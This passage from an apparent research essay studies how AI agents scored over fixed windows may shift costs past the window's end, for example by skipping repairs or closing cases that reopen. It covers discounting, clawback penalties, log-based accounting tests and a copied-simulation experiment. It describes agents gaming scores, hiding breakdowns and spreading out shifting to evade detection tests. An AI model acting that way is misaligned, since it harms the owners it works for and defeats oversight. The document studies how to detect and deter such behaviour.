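This is the same weight that discounting gives it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the two weights can differ if the chance of ending depends on the situation or on what the agent does. A shop that closes when it goes bankrupt is an example.

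With a 1% chance of ending at each step, the agent therefore skips the repair whenever the saving takes longer than 91 steps, just as it does when γ is a discount factor of 0.99. The agent no longer rushes before a deadline, but it now neglects slow benefits all the time. A realistic chance of ending may have to be very small. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process, controlled once an hour, that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which implies a γ of about 0.999998.

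Random ends also add noise. With a 1% chance of ending at each step, runs last 100 steps on average, but the standard deviation is also about 100. If the business earns 2 per step, the random stopping point typically shifts the total by about 200, which makes a gain of 6 hard to detect. Discounting the rewards gives the same average incentive without this noise. Random ends are mainly useful for an agent that reads its instructions and would otherwise plan around a date. Developers also need to set a maximum length, which an agent can plan for if it knows what it is. If the maximum is 300 steps, about 5% of runs will reach it.

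Discounting also biases an agent towards quicker success if it can finish the task early and gets its only reward at the end of a successful episode, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows. With γ at 0.99, a method that succeeds 90% of the time after 10 steps scores 0.81, while one that succeeds 95% of the time after 20 steps scores 0.78. So a coding agent with discounted rewards could prefer fast, less reliable fixes even if its episodes have no fixed deadline.

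Economists use random end points in experiments where people play a game repeatedly. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports mixed evidence that this changes people's behaviour. One study found that players trusted each other less in late rounds when the end was fixed. Another found no significant difference in cooperation between games with known, unknown and random ends.

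In *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games*, people seemed most far-sighted when they were paid for every round. Paying for one round picked at random biases people towards the present, because late rounds, unlike the first, occur only in long games, where each round is less likely to be picked. An owner who judges an agent on one randomly chosen day of its work could create the same bias.

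### Changing the reward later

A holdback delays the reward, and a clawback corrects it afterwards. These rules are easier to follow if we treat the saving of 10 as the cost of a breakdown that the repair prevents. The owner is still 6 better off with the repair.

A developer could include the breakdown in training in three ways. The simplest is to store the episode and wait for the later results before updating the model. Another is to update the model immediately, then correct the stored episode's return and train on it again. The third is to subtract the 10 from whichever episode is running when the machine breaks.

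| When the breakdown counts | Return if the agent skips the repair | Return if it repairs | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −4 | Skipping |
| Before the first update | −10 | −4 | Repairing |
| In a corrected return | 0, then −10 | −4 both times | Skipping, then repairing |
| In a later episode | 0 | −4 | Skipping |

Delaying a model's reward until the results arrive works, and it avoids one of the main drawbacks of a manager's holdback. Managers want a larger bonus if they have to wait for it, and they may take a job elsewhere, but neither problem arises with a model in training. The delay does hurt the developer, because by the time the results arrive, the model may have changed so much that its old episodes teach it little about its current behaviour. Waiting for results also rewards tricks that make the results look good, as happened in the loan task that Farquhar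 and colleagues used to test MONA.

Correcting a stored return later lets training continue before the outcome is known, but the first update uses the uncorrected return and pushes the model towards skipping maintenance. If the model stops doing repairs, later training has none to reinforce. The developer also has to trace the breakdown to the episode that caused it. This is easier than in a company if the log records which agent made each decision, but responsibility may still be split among ten agents that each skipped part of the maintenance.

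Applying the penalty to a later episode is the least effective option, though it sounds the most like recovering money from a manager. If training treats episodes separately, the penalty comes too late to affect the return for skipping the repair. It also lowers the return for every action in the later episode by the same 10, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Training may also teach the agent to hide the breakdown if it can. The penalty would work if the return covered both episodes, but that would just lengthen the evaluation window.

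### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the developer finds a skipped repair with probability p and corrects the stored return by subtracting a penalty F. Skipping then scores −pF on average, and repairing scores −4. The agent does the repair when

pF ≥ 4, or F ≥ 4/p.

This is enough for the example but not for other repairs. If p is 20% and F is 20, the average penalty is 4, so an agent would skip a repair that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 10. To make the agent do such a repair whenever it costs less than 10, and never when it costs more, the average penalty has to be 10.

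| Chance of finding a skipped repair | Smallest penalty that works here | Penalty that averages 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 8 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 50 |
| 5% | 80 | 200 |
| 1% | 400 | 1,000 |

A rule that takes back only what the agent gained, as the American clawback rule does with pay, would subtract 4. This rule works only if the developer finds every skipped repair.

False alarms raise the smallest penalty that works. If the developer wrongly penalises a fraction f of the agents that did the repair, that penalty becomes 4/(p − f). With p at 20% and f at 5%, it rises from 20 to about 27. If the developer penalises agents that did the repair as often as those that didn't, no penalty works.

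Large, rare penalties also slow learning. With a penalty that averages 10, the score for skipping has a standard deviation of 20 when p is 20%, and about 100 when p is 1%. At 1%, the agent needs roughly 25 times as many episodes to learn the same thing. So paying for more inspections can be worthwhile even if the developer could set any penalty.

### Agents without wealth, learning or a future

Clawbacks from managers fail when the manager has spent the money. An AI agent has no money of its own, but that need not limit penalties in training, which are only numbers. The training method may still limit them. If a developer caps penalties at 10 to keep training stable and detects only 20% of skipped repairs, the average penalty for skipping a repair is 2, so skipping is still worthwhile if it adds more than 2 to the agent's reward. If a deployed agent runs a shop, a fine taken from the shop's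 account only moves the owner's money.

Many deployed agents also have frozen weights, meaning the numbers set by training no longer change. Lowering such an agent's score after a breakdown can't teach it anything. The rule can affect its behaviour only if the agent knows the rule from its instructions or saved notes and has already been trained to care about its score. The corrected score can still help an owner choose between agents or a developer train the next version.

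The next version may also inherit the worn machine. Charging it for the breakdown would make it look worse for something its predecessor did. The formula for shaping suggests a fairer rule, which is to subtract the estimated value of the starting state as well as adding the value of the final one:

score = G + V(final state) − V(starting state).

Suppose a sound machine is worth 10 and a worn one is worth 0. A successor that inherits a worn machine and repairs it scores −4 + 10 − 0 = 6. One that inherits a sound machine and keeps it sound scores 0 + 10 − 10 = 0. Neither gets credit or blame for what the previous agent did. The machine's value at a handover is added to the old agent's score and subtracted from the new one's, so it cancels out of the total across all agents.

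The old agent gains from a high estimate at the handover and the new agent gains from a low one, so neither should be able to influence the estimate. The starting value matters only when agents begin from different states. Wodecki and colleagues point out that subtracting the same starting value from every agent's reward leaves the differences between agents unchanged.

### Accounting tests on action logs

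Owners can't always prevent boundary shifting, but they can look for it in a deployed agent's records. Each of the three main accounting tests has a version for an agent's action log, which lists individual decisions instead of a year's totals.

To adapt the test for abnormal spending, a researcher would estimate how much maintenance an agent normally does, given the machines' workload and condition. Suppose it usually services a machine after every 200 hours of use. Over the last ten days of 50 runs, the machines run for 20,000 hours in total, so 100 services would be normal. If the agent performs only 60, and services vary in number like independent random events, the shortfall is four standard deviations. An agent that skips repairs all year would pass this test, because its normal level of maintenance is already low. The researcher should therefore also base the estimate on other agents'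 maintenance or on what the machines need.

The bunching test checks whether results gather just above a target. If an agent has to resolve 100 cases a week, too few weeks with 99 and too many with 100 would suggest that the target affects what it does. Unlike accounting researchers, a developer can raise the target to 110 and see whether the gap moves to 109. But an agent that works normally and stops when it reaches the target produces the same pattern without shifting anything.

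The reversal test checks whether outcomes are undone in the next window. Accounting researchers look for a fall in the following year's total, but a researcher with an action log can match a case closed on Friday to the same case reopened on Monday. Suppose 12% of the cases an agent closes on Fridays reopen within a week, compared with 5% of those it closes on Tuesdays. That difference would be a reason to investigate, provided the Friday cases aren't harder. If another agent takes over on Monday, the researcher needs that agent's log too.

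A log is still weak evidence of why an agent acted. Wodecki and colleagues caution that recorded actions don't reveal a model's private reasoning. Using these tests as penalties in training would also be risky, because the agent could learn to avoid a visible jump by spreading its shifting over several weeks, so a developer should keep some tests out of training.

### Moving the end date in copied worlds

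Researchers can run an experiment to answer the question they can't answer from logs. Unlike accountants, they can copy a simulated business and change only the time at which scoring stops. Factory-simulator already has most of the features this requires. It can replay a recorded run up to a chosen period, then let an agent continue differently while outside events stay the same.

The moved-boundary experiment could work like this:

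1. An agent runs a business for 60 days without being told when scoring will end.
2. The researcher copies the business and the agent's memory.
3. In one copy, scoring ends on day 90. In the other, it ends on day 120. Both businesses keep running until day 180, and the agent's instructions say that the owner will keep the business after scoring ends.
4. On day 88, a machine needs a repair that costs 4 immediately and saves 10 between days 91 and 100.
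5. The researcher compares how often the agents do the repair, and how much each business is worth to its owner on day 180.

Only the second scoring period includes the saving. The experiment needs several groups of agents, because an agent can time its work to fit a window without knowing the date.

| What the agent knows | What the researcher changes | What fewer repairs with the shorter period would mean |
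|---|---|---|
| The date scoring ends | Day 90 or day 120 | The agent plans around the date |
| Nothing about the date | Day 90 or day 120 | The date has leaked to the agent |
| Nothing about the date | Training in 10-day or 60-day episodes | The agent learned a habit in training |

The second group is a check on the experiment. Its agents receive identical information in both copies, so they should behave the same way apart from chance. The third group is the most expensive because it needs new training. The training episodes would have to include machines that need repairs, and the saving would have to arrive after the short episodes end but within most of the long ones.

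If agents did the repair 80% of the time with the later date and 60% with the earlier one, the researcher would need about 80 copies in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The copies should come from many different 60-day histories, since 80 copies of one business would mostly show how agents behave in that business. The 20-percentage-point difference would cost the owner an average of 1.2 per repair needed.

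When the researcher copies the agent, Factory-simulator restores the factory's history, but the researcher has to restore the agent's memory and any messages between agents. The agent then has to make new decisions, because replaying its old ones would hide any response to the new date.

Researchers could tell another group of agents that the business will close on day 90, and actually stop the simulation then. A sensible agent should skip the repair in that case. If agents skip it equally often when the owner will keep the business, they are treating the end of scoring as the end of the business.
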